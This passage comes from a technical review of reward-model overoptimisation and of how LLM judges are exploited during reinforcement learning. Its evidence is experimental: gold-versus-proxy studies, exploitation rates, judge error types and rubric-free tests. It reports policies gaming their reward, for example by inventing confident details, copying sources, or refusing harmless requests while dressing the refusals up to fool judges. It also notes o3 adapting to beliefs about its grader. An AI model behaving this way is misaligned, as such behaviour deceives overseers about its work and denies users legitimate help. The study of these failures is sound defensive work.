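More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did barely better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times didn't improve the gold score, whereas training on four times as many different comparisons improved it a lot. Wang and colleagues also found that more data helped with current open models. When they picked the best of 64 answers, the share of the proxy's gain that the gold score didn't match fell from 42% with 5,000 training comparisons to 25% with 20,000 and 17% with 80,000.

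The evidence on policy size is mixed. Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2B and 6B parameters and found that the larger one gained less from optimisation but peaked at almost the same divergence. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained policies to write stories and found that larger policies peaked earlier under one type of judge, with the 4B policy peaking around step 320 and the 8B policy around step 130. The first study measured progress in divergence and the second in steps, so a larger policy may reach the same divergence in fewer steps. Either way, the 8B policy's earlier peak matters to anyone who schedules evaluations by training step.

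In the original experiments, policies trained with and without a penalty on KL divergence had the same gold score at any given divergence, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Wang and colleagues trained with a modest penalty and saw the gold score level off instead of falling. In an exploratory run with a weaker penalty, it fell slightly from its peak, by 0.067 standard deviations. But keeping a policy close to its starting point can also lower quality. In Raychev and colleagues' experiments, the weakest of five constraints led to the highest gold ratings.

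In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues repeated the original study with open models: a 1.4B policy, a 7B gold model and proxies of 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They reproduced the main trends, but with best-of-n the decline was hard to see until they reversed a quarter of the training labels. Human labellers disagree about as often, so clean synthetic labels can make a proxy look safer than it would be in practice. Scoring up to 12,500 answers for each of 1,000 prompts took about 700 hours on a high-end graphics processor, which limits how far a small team can push best-of-n.

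Coste and colleagues needed a large KL penalty to prevent the decline in reinforcement learning when they used a single proxy, and that penalty lowered quality considerably. With five proxies that differed only in their random seeds, a penalty one-twentieth as large was enough, as long as the reward was the lowest of the five scores or included a deduction for disagreement among them.

### Accuracy on a fixed test is not enough

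Choosing the proxy that agrees most often with the gold model on held-out pairs may not be a reliable substitute for running the optimisation. Of Coste and colleagues' five proxies, the one with the worst held-out loss showed no decline under best-of-n, while some with better losses did show one.

Raychev and colleagues studied this more directly. Their gold model was a 32B judge trained on pairs of Reddit stories, with readers' votes determining which was better. They trained smaller judges on its verdicts. Some of these were direct judges, which gave a verdict immediately, and others reasoned first. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often at every size, yet policies trained on the direct judges reached a higher peak gold rating in seven of eight matched comparisons. Even within a single judge's training, a checkpoint with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than a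 later one with 82.3%.

The two types of judge also learned by different methods, so the experiment doesn't show that reasoning caused the difference. It does show that a test on fixed answers can rank judges in the wrong order. As the policy changes, it writes answers unlike those in the test, and the judge needs to be accurate on these new answers, so a rehearsal has to include optimising the policy against the judge.

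### Why random error alone cannot cause a fall

In the earlier example of a proxy with an independent, normally distributed error, the gold score rose half as fast as the proxy because the two variances were equal. Gao and colleagues give the general rule:

gold gain = proxy gain × V(gold) / (V(gold) + V(error))

where V is the variance. If the gold score has a variance of 4 and the error a variance of 1, each point of proxy gain brings 0.8 points of gold gain. With the variances the other way round, it brings 0.2. The fraction never reaches zero, however large the error.

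A falling gold score therefore needs another explanation, most likely a proxy error that grows as training moves the policy toward answers unlike those in the comparisons. For example, if all the answers in the comparisons were under 300 words and the longer one was usually better, the proxy would learn to reward length and would still do so at 1,000 words, where extra length makes answers worse. Gao and colleagues attribute the erosion term b mostly to failures of this kind. Random errors with an unusual distribution could also invalidate the formula, so a fall is strong evidence of systematic error but not proof.

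The same reasoning applies when the gold score levels off. If the proxy's error is purely random, the share of the proxy's gain that is not matched by the gold score should stay constant. In one of Wang and colleagues' runs, this share rose from 7% at step 50 to 39% at step 600. The gold score stopped improving around step 370, so almost none of the proxy reward gained after that point reflected a gain in the gold score. A growing share can therefore reveal a problem before the gold score falls.

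### How far to optimise with a given amount of data

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the effect of data. Aouad and colleagues proposed one in September 2026, after running a larger version of the experiment. Their gold model has 70B parameters, and their proxies have 0.6B to 4B. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and evaluated them on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each.

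Their theory treats optimisation as choosing the best of many random draws. The best of m draws from a normal distribution lies about √(2 ln m) standard deviations above the mean. A divergence budget of K nats allows a choice among roughly eᴷ answers. But M comparisons carry information about at most 2M answers, and only some fraction p of those are relevant to a particular prompt. The gain in gold score therefore cannot exceed

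σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the standard deviation of the gold scores. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit, so the gain scales roughly as √min(ln M, K).

The experiments support the part about data. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score. A curve in ln M explained 99.0%, so the results barely separate the two, but √M (80.3%) and M (57.1%) fitted much worse. Under either good fit, the returns from more data diminish steeply. If p is 1, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the theoretical limit by only about 40%.

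Aouad and colleagues recommend a divergence budget that grows with ln(pM). A smaller budget misses possible gains, and a larger one risks fitting errors in the proxy. Nobody knows p for a real task, so the rule is more useful for adjusting a budget than for setting one. Ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more nats (ln 10). If a rehearsal with 5,000 comparisons peaked at 4 nats, the budget under this rule would be roughly 6.3 nats with 50,000.

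These figures apply to best-of-n and to a closely related method that reweights existing answers. Aouad and colleagues didn't train policies, and reinforcement learning produces far more divergence for the same gain. A developer who plans to use reinforcement learning therefore has to find the peak by running it.

### Hiding some qualities from a composite reward

The experiments so far use a single gold score, which can show that quality fell but not which attribute got worse. To rehearse for a composite reward, a developer can split the gold score into attributes, include only some of them in the reward, and track the rest.

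Suppose the task is to answer a customer's question about a product and describe the product from a table of facts, which makes the truth easy to check. The developer scores each answer from 0 to 100 on five attributes and trains on the average of the first three. A control run starts from the same policy and uses the same prompts but trains on all five. The results below are invented.

| Attribute | In the main reward? | Start | After main run | After control run |
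|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answered correctly | Yes | 60 | 72 | 70 |
| Listed facts included | Yes | 50 | 75 | 66 |
| Required layout | Yes | 55 | 80 | 68 |
| Statements the table supports | No | 70 | 61 | 73 |
| Brevity | No | 65 | 40 | 60 |
| Average of the three rewarded | | 55 | 76 | 68 |
| Average of all five | | 60 | 66 | 67 |

The average of all five scores rises by about 6 points in the main run, so a single gold score would have made the training look successful. The separate scores show that the policy makes more unsupported statements and that its outputs are much longer.

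The control run shows how much of this comes from leaving the attributes out. Brevity falls by 25 points in the main run but also by 5 in the control, perhaps because including more facts takes more words. The omission therefore accounts for about 20 points. Support for statements falls by 9 points in the main run but rises by 3 in the control, so the omission accounts for about 12 points. Without a control, the developer would overestimate the effect on brevity and underestimate the effect on truthfulness. The developer needs several random seeds per run to tell such differences from chance.

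In this first stage the reward uses exact scores, so any harm comes from the missing attributes or from the way the reward combines the others. In a second stage, the developer replaces the exact scores with scores from the judge intended for the real run, and any further decline comes from the judge. It is also useful to repeat the exercise with different attributes hidden, because a quality that conflicts with one set of rewarded attributes may be unharmed by another. With five attributes, there are ten ways to hide two.

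A few published experiments come close to this design, but none appears to have combined several gold attributes, a reward that permanently leaves some of them out, and a separate record of each attribute.

*From Refuse to Richness* (2026) trained models to write long answers and measured how many rubric items the answers covered and how well their statements were grounded in evidence, leaving each quality out of the reward in turn. Rewarding only the rubric raised coverage sharply, but grounding collapsed. Rewarding only factual accuracy raised grounding quickly, while coverage stayed at or below its starting level. In early runs with one model, answers also got shorter within a few steps, since writing fewer sentences is the safest way to avoid unsupported ones. All these changes happened within about the first hundred steps.

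*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) tests a reward that leaves out acceptable answers rather than qualities. The researchers trained one policy on a reference list of acceptable answers and another on an incomplete list from a language model. They scored both against the full reference list throughout. The first averaged 91.3% accuracy over three seeds and the second 72.2%. The researchers note that the first policy had an advantage because its reward and its test used the same list.

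An earlier study, *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* (2024), built a reward from visible features such as length, repetition and relevance, and tracked the score from a gold reward model during training. It aimed to imitate the gold score, not to find out what happens to omitted qualities. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removed a random part of each rubric at every training step, so no criterion stayed hidden for long. In its medical runs, removing 20% to 50% of the criteria did not lower the gold score late in training. At 60%, the score fell slightly below that of ordinary training. Other researchers plant a known bias in the judge and check whether the policy exploits it, which tests for a faulty judge rather than a missing criterion.

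### When the average hides the damage

Wang and colleagues come closest to showing what happens to a quality that a realistic reward leaves out. They trained two small policies, based on the open models Qwen and Llama, against proxies built from the same two models. Neither proxy could distinguish true statements from false ones. After training, the researchers asked each policy 300 factual questions and another 300 about things that don't exist, such as made-up studies and towns.

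| Policy and proxy | Factual questions answered correctly | Factual questions left unanswered | Invented details about nonexistent things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen before training | 41% | 10% | 83% |
| Qwen with Qwen proxy | 35% | 10% | 97% |
| Qwen with Llama proxy | 21% | 67% | 17% |
| Llama before training | 35% | 21% | 95% |
| Llama with Qwen proxy | 30% | 10% | 100% |
| Llama with Llama proxy | 2% | 98% | 30% |

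Leaving out factual accuracy had opposite effects under the two proxies. The Qwen proxy gave higher scores to confident details, and its policies invented even more of them. The Llama proxy rewarded answers that looked diligent, and its policies learned to explain how to look something up instead of answering. A coverage list would have marked factual accuracy as uncovered in both cases, but only a measurement could show the direction of the effect.

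A third behaviour, sycophancy, changed little. The policies' tendency to adopt a wrong answer that the user suggested stayed within 9 percentage points of its starting level in every case. Neither proxy penalised sycophancy or gave extra reward for it. Omitting a quality from the reward leaves it unprotected, but whether it declines seems to depend on whether the reward favours something that conflicts with it.

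In these runs, the average gold score levelled off without any marked fall. Gold scores could reflect some of the damage, since they were clearly lower for answers that repeated a user's mistake. But the ordinary evaluation prompts rarely contained such mistakes, so the damage barely affected the average. An evaluation therefore needs to include prompts on which each hidden quality can fail.

### What a synthetic gold score cannot show

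A gold model's scores count as true only within the rehearsal. Gao and colleagues point out that real training has another source of overoptimisation, because people's labels don't always match what they want. For example, a labeller may choose an answer that only appears to do what the prompt asked. The rehearsal leaves out this mismatch because the gold model both replaces the labellers and defines the true score.

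The gold model may also be unreliable on the answers that training produces. Raychev and colleagues found that their gold judge agreed with Reddit's votes on 79% of held-out pairs of human-written stories, but they had no human ratings of the trained policies' stories. When they used another judge from the same model family to compare the best outputs of their two types of run, the type that the gold judge had favoured won 42 of 80 comparisons, which is no clear advantage. Using gold models from different families, as Wang and colleagues did, reduces the risk that they share a quirk. Their two gold models agreed with each other on 91% of pairs, and judges from a third family agreed with them on about 86%, but agreement among models doesn't establish that people would agree.

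The gold score cannot measure some qualities. In one of Raychev and colleagues' settings, 94% of the stories from a highly rated checkpoint began with the same line. The gold judge compared pairs of stories written for the same prompt, so it could not detect repetition across prompts. The five-attribute design has the same limitation. If its designers didn't think to score tone, it won't record a change in tone, however exact the other scores are.

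Most of these rehearsals used small policies. Gao and colleagues expected their curves to stop holding once models could deliberately manipulate the proxy, which theirs could not. The o3 checkpoints that adapted their behaviour to beliefs about the grader suggest this is no longer a remote concern. A rehearsal with a 1B policy can show which qualities are at risk and expose weaknesses in a judge, but it may miss ways of gaining reward that only a stronger policy would find.

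## Regrading with stronger judges that training never used

A rehearsal uses a stand-in for the real task, so the developer still has to check what the real policy learned from the real judge. One way is for stronger judges to regrade the same answers, keeping the prompts, criteria and weights fixed so that any difference between the two scores comes from the judges. This can reveal where the training judge gave credit wrongly, but it can't measure qualities that the rubric leaves out.

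### The reference panel

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 science prompts. They ran each subject twice, changing only the training judge, which was GPT-4o-mini in one run and GPT-OSS-120B in the other. Their reference panel was GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which come from three companies. The panel received the same grading instructions as the training judges, but its grades were never used in the reward.

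Before training, the researchers had several candidate judges mark the starting policy's answers to 1,000 prompts in each subject, then compared these marks with the panel's majority vote. In the table, undeserved credit is the share of all criteria that the candidate judge marked as met but the panel's majority did not.

| Candidate judge | Agreement, medicine | Undeserved credit, medicine | Agreement, science | Undeserved credit, science |
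|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 4.8% | 92.1% | 5.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | 75.8% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 37.1% | 67.5% | 31.0% |

GPT-OSS-120B was the strong training judge, and GPT-4o-mini was the weak one. Each panel member agreed with the other two on 95% to 97% of criteria.

The agreement rate does not show whether a judge errs by being too lenient or too strict. The difference matters in training because a policy can learn to collect undeserved credit but gains nothing when a judge is too strict. On science answers, GPT-4o-mini gave undeserved credit on 19.8% of criteria and withheld deserved credit on 4.4%, so a policy could exploit about four in five of the judge's errors.

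### The exploitation rate

A policy in training usually improves and exploits its judge at the same time. To separate the two, Mahmoud and colleagues look only at what the policy has just learned to get credit for. At each checkpoint, they find the criteria that the training judge marks as met now but did not mark as met at the previous checkpoint, 25 steps earlier. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit that all three panel members reject:

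exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects / weight of all newly credited criteria

This invented example uses one prompt, about a baby with a fever. The middle columns give the training judge's marks at two successive checkpoints.

| Criterion | Weight | Met before? | Met now? | Panel members who accept it now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says when to seek urgent care | 5 | No | Yes | 3 |
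| Gives a dose and explains how the baby's weight affects it | 4 | No | Yes | 0 |
| Names three signs of dehydration | 3 | No | Yes | 1 |
| Advises frequent drinks | 2 | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| Warns against aspirin | 4 | Yes | No | 0 |

The training judge's score rises from 6/18, or 0.33, to 14/18, or 0.78. The newly credited criteria have a total weight of 5 + 4 + 3 = 12. The dose criterion is the only one of these that all three panel members reject, so the exploitation rate is 4/12, or 33%. The last two criteria don't enter the calculation because neither gained credit between the checkpoints. A real calculation sums the weights over all evaluation prompts before dividing.

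Even a policy that had stopped changing would have a rate above zero, because it writes a new answer each time and the judge makes mistakes on some of them. The rate can also rise because genuine improvement has slowed. If 60 points of new credit are genuine and 40 are undeserved, the rate is 40%. If the genuine part later falls to 20 points and the undeserved part stays at 40, the rate is 67%, even though the policy gains undeserved credit no faster than before. The two weights are therefore worth recording along with their ratio.

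### What the panel found

Mahmoud and colleagues calculated the rate on 300 test prompts per subject, which takes 900 gradings per checkpoint if a judge marks a whole rubric at once.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

So by the end of the medical run with the weak judge, about two thirds of the new credit was credit that no panel member would have given. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, earned higher scores from the panel, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

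In the weak judge's medical run, the panel's score for the policy still rose from 0.25 before training to 0.38 at step 250, then stalled, slipping to 0.36 by step 450. The training judge's score kept rising to the end of the run, so it didn't indicate when to stop training.

The researchers tested the medical policies on HealthBench, a benchmark with physician-written rubrics, using another model, GPT-4.1, as the grader. The policy trained with the weak judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The paper puts this loss at a quarter of the gain, but the scores it lists give about a fifth. The policy trained with the strong judge started at the same score, reached 0.319 at step 350 and was still at 0.316 at step 450. Both policies finished above their starting score. The researchers trained only once in each setting, so they can't tell how much the curves vary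 with the random seed.

### Three kinds of judge error

Across the four runs, the researchers collected 53,447 cases in which the training judge gave credit and the whole panel refused it. They had GPT-5.4 describe why each error happened and a smaller model sort the descriptions. The errors fell into three groups of similar size:

- Partial credit for a compound criterion (36.0%). The criterion asks for a dose and the reason for it, and the answer gives only the dose.
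- Reading in what the answer leaves unsaid (34.6%). The criterion requires a statement that antibiotics don't work on viruses. The answer calls the illness viral and recommends rest, and the judge infers the statement.
- Loose matching (29.4%). The criterion asks for a specific claim about a drug's effect on the kidneys, and the judge accepts a general remark about side effects.

(The examples are invented.) The grading instructions told every judge to mark a criterion as met only if every part of it was met, so a strict prompt evidently doesn't prevent the most common error. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. A developer can therefore learn which errors to expect from a small sample early in the run. One reservation is that GPT-5.4 was also on the panel, so it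 was explaining disagreements that involved its own grades.

### How far to trust a unanimous rejection

Mahmoud and colleagues count a credit as undeserved only if all three panel members reject it. In the fever example, only two of the three rejected the credit for the dehydration criterion, so a majority rule would have given a rate of 7/12, or 58%, instead of 33%. The unanimous rule can never give a higher rate than the majority rule.

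The researchers therefore describe their rates as lower bounds on the true share of undeserved credit. Suppose each panel member correctly rejects 90% of the criteria that an answer fails to meet, and their mistakes are unrelated. All three then reject only 73% of those criteria (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), so the rate misses more than a quarter of the undeserved credit. If each member also wrongly rejects 10% of the criteria that an answer does meet, all three do so in just 0.1% of cases. But models learn from similar text and often make the same mistakes, so wrong unanimous rejections are probably much more common. With enough of them, the rate could exceed the true share and would no longer be a lower bound.

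Individual rejections can be wrong. In *Investigating the Role of Reasoning-Language Alignment in Monolingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a judge gave the lowest score, 1, to an answer that named the right species of dragon and quoted the sentence it came from. A human reviewer gave the same answer a 4. The researchers suspect that an extra framing sentence caused the low score.

Requiring several judgements to agree helps. The education company MagicSchool uses judges to look for rare failures in the output of its AI tools for schools, and false alarms had swamped its analysts. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Russell, 2026) reports that the company began to flag an answer only if repeated runs of a judge all failed it, and also softened the rubrics and chose a judge model for each check. Confirmed false alarms fell by 99%, and the judges still caught every case in a test set of severe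 failures. The share of flags that were correct rose from 0.6% to 49%, so about half were still wrong. False alarms are a bigger problem for MagicSchool than in a training run, because failures are much rarer in its output than undeserved credit is in training.

Mahmoud and colleagues tested their panel against medical and science experts who had marked about 3,200 criteria in each subject as met or not met. They report macro-F1, which is the average of two scores, one for each mark. Each score combines how often the grader is right when it gives that mark with the share of the experts' uses of that mark that it matches. A grader therefore can't do well by always giving the more common mark.

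| Grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| Individual panel members | 79.7–80.9 | 79.4–81.3 |
| Unanimous panel | 80.5 | 80.3 |

The researchers say that panel members' scores are in the range of agreement between human graders. The table supports the finding about the weak judge, which clearly agrees with the experts less than the panel does. It gives less support to the finding about the strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, which matched the experts about as well as the panel did. When the two disagree, there is no obvious reason to assume the panel is right, so some of the 15–28% of new credit that the panel rejected in those runs may have been deserved.

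The experts also graded answers from older GPT-4 models, under different rubrics. Nobody in this study compared the panel's grades with human grades on the trained policies' answers, where a judge is most likely to go wrong. A developer can make this comparison cheaply by having an expert review a few dozen of the panel's unanimous rejections from the last checkpoint, without seeing which judge gave which assessment.

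### When a change of judge changes the result

Stronger judges are often stricter, and more so with some models than with others. In the pilot study *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), two models answered questions that the supplied material covered only in part, and a judge looked for claims they had added. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, the rates of added claims were almost the same, at 0.25 for Haiku's own answers and 0.26 for a Llama model's. When the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 judged the same answers, the rates were 0.56 for Haiku and 0.41 for Llama, which put Llama clearly ahead.

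Haiku may have gone easy on its own writing, or it may have been worse at spotting the kind of claim it adds. The study couldn't separate these explanations. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) planted contradictions in source passages, had various models judge the resulting answers, and found no robust evidence that judges broadly miss errors in answers from their own model. Mixing model families in a panel is still an easy precaution, but favouritism may not be the best argument for it. In Mahmoud and colleagues' study, both training judges and one panel member came from OpenAI. If that member shared the training judges' leniency, the unanimous rule would have lowered the measured exploitation rate.

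A developer should regrade the starting policy's answers whenever the judge changes, and should report each panel member's result separately. If one judge's scores fall and the others' stay level, the average will show a small decline that matches none of the individual results.

### Judges that lack the facts

A stronger judge may still lack the knowledge to grade an answer correctly. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) tested judges on 4,530 answers to questions about a type of solar cell, where the researchers could compute whether each answer was correct. Without the reference answer, one judge graded 55.2% of answers correctly and a smaller one 49.2%. Supplying relevant passages from the literature raised these figures to 67.7% and 70.5%, respectively, which is still poor, because a few passages can't confirm a figure that summarises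 many papers. With the reference answer, the smaller judge accepted 17.0% of wrong answers and rejected 7.3% of correct ones.

The danger increases when a policy trains on such verdicts. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) studied models that train on their own judgements without a reference answer, and found that a model's verdict on an answer it has been shown does not reliably track whether that answer is correct. So wherever a correct answer exists, the reference panel should have it, even if the training judge did not.

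### Answers that receive no score

Some judging tools return no score for certain answers, so the average covers only the rest. This is a serious problem if training makes unscorable answers more common.

Nagori (2026), in *Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer*, trained models for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search finds relevant passages and the model answers from them. The rewards measured the qualities that judges usually score, but did so by matching words, which took little compute. Many of the trained models learned to copy the passages. RAGAS Faithfulness, a popular tool that estimates how far the passages support an answer, returned no score for 28–41% of the answers from models that copied heavily, compared with 4–7% of the original model's answers to the same questions.

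The copying harmed accuracy. On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions with known answers, policies from the same training pipeline had an average accuracy of 0.21, compared with 0.51 for the original model. Nagori counted only answers that a policy stated itself. Across twelve retrained policies, those that copied more tended to be less accurate (correlation −0.74). A judge without the known answers would have rated the copied text as highly faithful, since a copied passage can hardly contradict its source. Copying did less harm when a policy stated its answer first, because the answer remained intact and the copied text only added clutter.

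A developer should report the share of answers scored next to every average, and calculate how much the unscored answers could change that average. Suppose a trained policy averages 0.90 on the 65% of its answers that received a score, and the original model averages 0.80 on 95%. If all the unscored answers deserve 0, the averages become 0.59 and 0.76. If they all deserve 1, the averages become 0.94 and 0.81. The apparent improvement of 0.10 could be a substantial decline, and the only way to find out is to have a person or another judge read the unscored answers.

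Copying needs its own remedy, because copied text is faithful to its source and a high faithfulness score for it is accurate. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) found that among answers to the same question, those that copied more scored higher on a reward for supported sentences. One policy trained on this reward nearly stopped writing sentences of its own. The researchers responded by giving copied sentences no credit, however well supported. The same rule works for evaluation. The judge scores only the sentences that the policy wrote itself, and the developer reports the share of copied text separately.

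The tool can also be too harsh. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* compared RAGAS with a person's marks on twenty answers. Five of the answers contained no unsupported claims, yet RAGAS gave all twenty less than full marks. It treated statements such as "I don't have that information" as unsupported. If a policy learned to admit what it doesn't know, RAGAS would lower its score for becoming more honest.

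### Broken output that still earns approval

*Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (Fetanat, 2026) repeated an earlier evaluation, on 421 Python problems, of the original Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and two versions of it trained with GRPO, one on test results and the other on a strong judge's verdicts. In the first evaluation, all three models wrote code with invalid syntax less than 0.5% of the time. In the repeat, the original model's rate was unchanged, but the rate was 66.9% for the version trained on the judge's verdicts and 63.0% for the version trained on test results. Most of the errors were an extra closing bracket, which stops a program from running.

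The evaluation's judge, Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct, read the code without running it. The main score was Pass@32, the estimated chance that at least one of 32 attempts at a problem succeeds. For the version with the judge's reward, this score fell only from 96.7% to 94.0%.

Two weaknesses together hid the damage. The judge approved 61% of the invalid answers, compared with 83% of the valid ones, even though it was given a correct solution. Pass@32 also counts a problem as solved if the judge approves any one of 32 attempts. If a judge wrongly approved just 10% of invalid answers, independently each time, it would approve at least one out of 32 in 97% of cases. When Fetanat counted single attempts, the judge approved 84% of the original model's answers and 68% of the damaged version's. With 128 attempts, the difference was less than one percentage point.

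Fetanat could not find the cause. The version that never trained on a judge's verdicts broke in the same way, and the released files may be faulty or the software may have loaded them incorrectly. The study is therefore not evidence that reinforcement learning taught a policy to write broken code, but it shows that a strong judge's score can barely change while most of the output becomes useless.

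A free syntax check catches this. When Fetanat required an answer to pass Python's parser as well as the judge, the single-attempt score fell by 0.2 points for the original model and by 40.5 points for the version trained with the judge's reward. The parser can't show whether valid code is correct, so running tests is better where they exist. But tests can be faulty too. One of the two problem sets didn't give the models the function names its tests used, and supplying them raised the original model's score on that set from 12% to 79% with 128 attempts.

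Simple counts can serve a similar purpose for prose, which has no parser. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), a model trained to write stories with ordinary rubric rewards repeated itself more after training, and its repetition score rose from 11.5 to 13.6. Its stories also contained strings of stray symbols mid-sentence.

A developer can test a judge for such blindness before relying on it. Fetanat took undamaged answers from the original model and added one surplus bracket to about 60% of them. The judge's Pass@32 only fell from 96.2% to 96.0%, while its single-attempt score fell from 84% to 69%. A developer who ran this test would know to ignore Pass@32. The same method works for any quality on the coverage list. The developer can add false statements or padding to good answers, or remove steps from them, in known amounts and measure how far the score drops.

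### Answers that fool judges the policy never met

The reference panel protects against exploitation only if the tricks that work on the training judge fail on the panel. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026; Meta and Yale) describes a case where the tricks worked on both.

The researchers used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge and trained smaller Qwen3 models to imitate its 0-to-9 scores. Some of these smaller judges scored answers immediately, while others reasoned first. They then trained policies on each smaller judge's scores and had the gold judge regrade the policies' answers throughout training.

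Regrading worked as intended for policies trained with judges that didn't reason. These policies came close to the maximum score from their training judges, while their scores from the gold judge rose and then fell sharply. Using larger training judges delayed the fall but didn't prevent it. Giving a 14B judge rubrics generated by the gold judge didn't prevent it either.

With the reasoning judges, the gold scores rose too, slowly for about 700 to 1,000 steps and then sharply. The researchers read 100 answers from one of these policies, based on Llama-3.1-8B, and found that it consistently refused harmless requests, such as one for a short essay on good habits, and surrounded the refusals with text that made them look correct. A developer who looked only at the two curves would have missed this and concluded that the training had succeeded. The researchers rewrote the gold judge's instructions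 several times to warn against the trick, but it still gave high scores.

The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge that played no part in the training. On the creative-writing part of the benchmark Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1 preferred this small policy's answers to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time, which placed the policy above Gemini 2.5, a far more capable model. It scored only 39% on the benchmark's hard prompts, but a policy trained on pairwise comparisons scored 86% there using a similar approach.

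It is unclear how much this undermines a panel like Mahmoud and colleagues'. The gold judge was not fully independent of the training, because the reasoning judges had learned from its written reasoning as well as its scores. When Liu and colleagues withheld that reasoning, the policies no longer did well with the gold judge. Policies based on Qwen models were also less successful. And gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 both come from OpenAI, so the study doesn't show whether judges from three companies would all have overrated the same answers. These limits offer little reassurance, though, because GPT-4.1 overrated the answers despite having a different task, different prompts and no reported link to the training judge.

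Liu and colleagues recommend using several judges and several versions of the judging prompt, updating them as the policy changes, and training judges on deceptive answers. *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component*, a post from the University of New Hampshire, suggests reducing the dependence on judges with human-written reference material that a model could not regenerate from the question alone, such as a list of the facts a good answer contains.

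The quickest protection is to read the answers. The Llama policy's trick was obvious from a handful of them, and a count of refusals on harmless requests would have revealed it without any reading. Reading is especially worthwhile when the panel's score jumps late in a run, because real improvement on open-ended tasks is seldom sudden.

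## Judging answers without the rubric

Reading a handful of answers can reveal an obvious fault, such as a refusal, but it is less reliable when training has added a few false statements to each answer or made every answer three times as long. A stronger judge with the same rubric can miss such damage too, so the developer also needs rubric-free judging, in which a judge compares or rates answers without seeing the rubric.

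### The paired test

The most informative design uses the same judges twice:

1. The starting policy and the trained policy answer the same new prompts.
2. The judges decide which answer does better by the rubric.
3. The same judges see the question and both answers without the rubric, and decide which answer is better overall.
4. They also rate each answer on separate dimensions, such as completeness and factual correctness.

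The judges, prompts and answers stay the same, so if the verdict flips between steps 2 and 3, the cause must be what the judges were told to look for. The ratings in step 4 then suggest which quality the rubric missed.

Mahmoud and colleagues ran this test on 500 medical prompts. The three reference judges from their panel compared the starting policy with the policy trained with their strong judge. With the rubric, the judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, they preferred the starting policy on 78.4%. On 432 prompts, there was a majority winner both with and without the rubric. The trained policy won with the rubric and lost without it on 304 of these, and the reverse happened on only 8.

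The judges' average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, were as follows.

| Dimension | Starting policy | Trained policy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Judges who never saw the rubric also found the trained policy's answers more complete, so the policy did learn what the rubric rewards. The main drawback is that its answers became much longer. Each of the three judges individually also preferred the starting policy, on 68% to 73% of prompts.

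The rubric-free instructions, however, favoured the starting policy, whose answers were shorter. They told the judges to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. That standard is sensible for medical advice, but a developer who repeats the test should also run it with a bare question such as "Which answer is better?" to see whether the judges reach the same verdict.

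The starting policy also did better than the trained policy in the other three training runs, where GPT-5.4 judged answers without the rubric. In medicine, overall quality fell by 2.26 points with the weak training judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. All four runs used rubrics from the same collection, so the rubrics alone don't determine how much quality falls. The stronger training judge removed more than half of the loss in medicine and most of it in science.

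On prompts from HealthBench, the benchmark with physician-written rubrics, the two methods disagreed less. Among the 718 prompts with a majority winner under both, the trained policy won 68% with the rubric, and the starting policy won 57% without it. Overall quality fell by only 0.24 points. Answer length is a more likely reason for this smaller loss than the greater weight HealthBench rubrics give to faults, which Mahmoud and colleagues note. The trained policy's answers became 1.7 times as long on these prompts, compared with 2.8 times on the researchers' own prompts. The policy never trained on the HealthBench rubrics, so they can't have affected how it wrote.

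### What the rubrics rewarded

To find out what the rubrics had encouraged, the researchers had a language model classify all 12,956 rubric items for the 500 prompts, or about 26 per prompt. Presence-based items, which give credit when an answer contains something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the weight. Absence-based items, which check that an answer has no errors or other faults, carried 8.6%. The remaining 1.1% fitted neither class.

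| Type of item | Class | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States a specific fact | Presence | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
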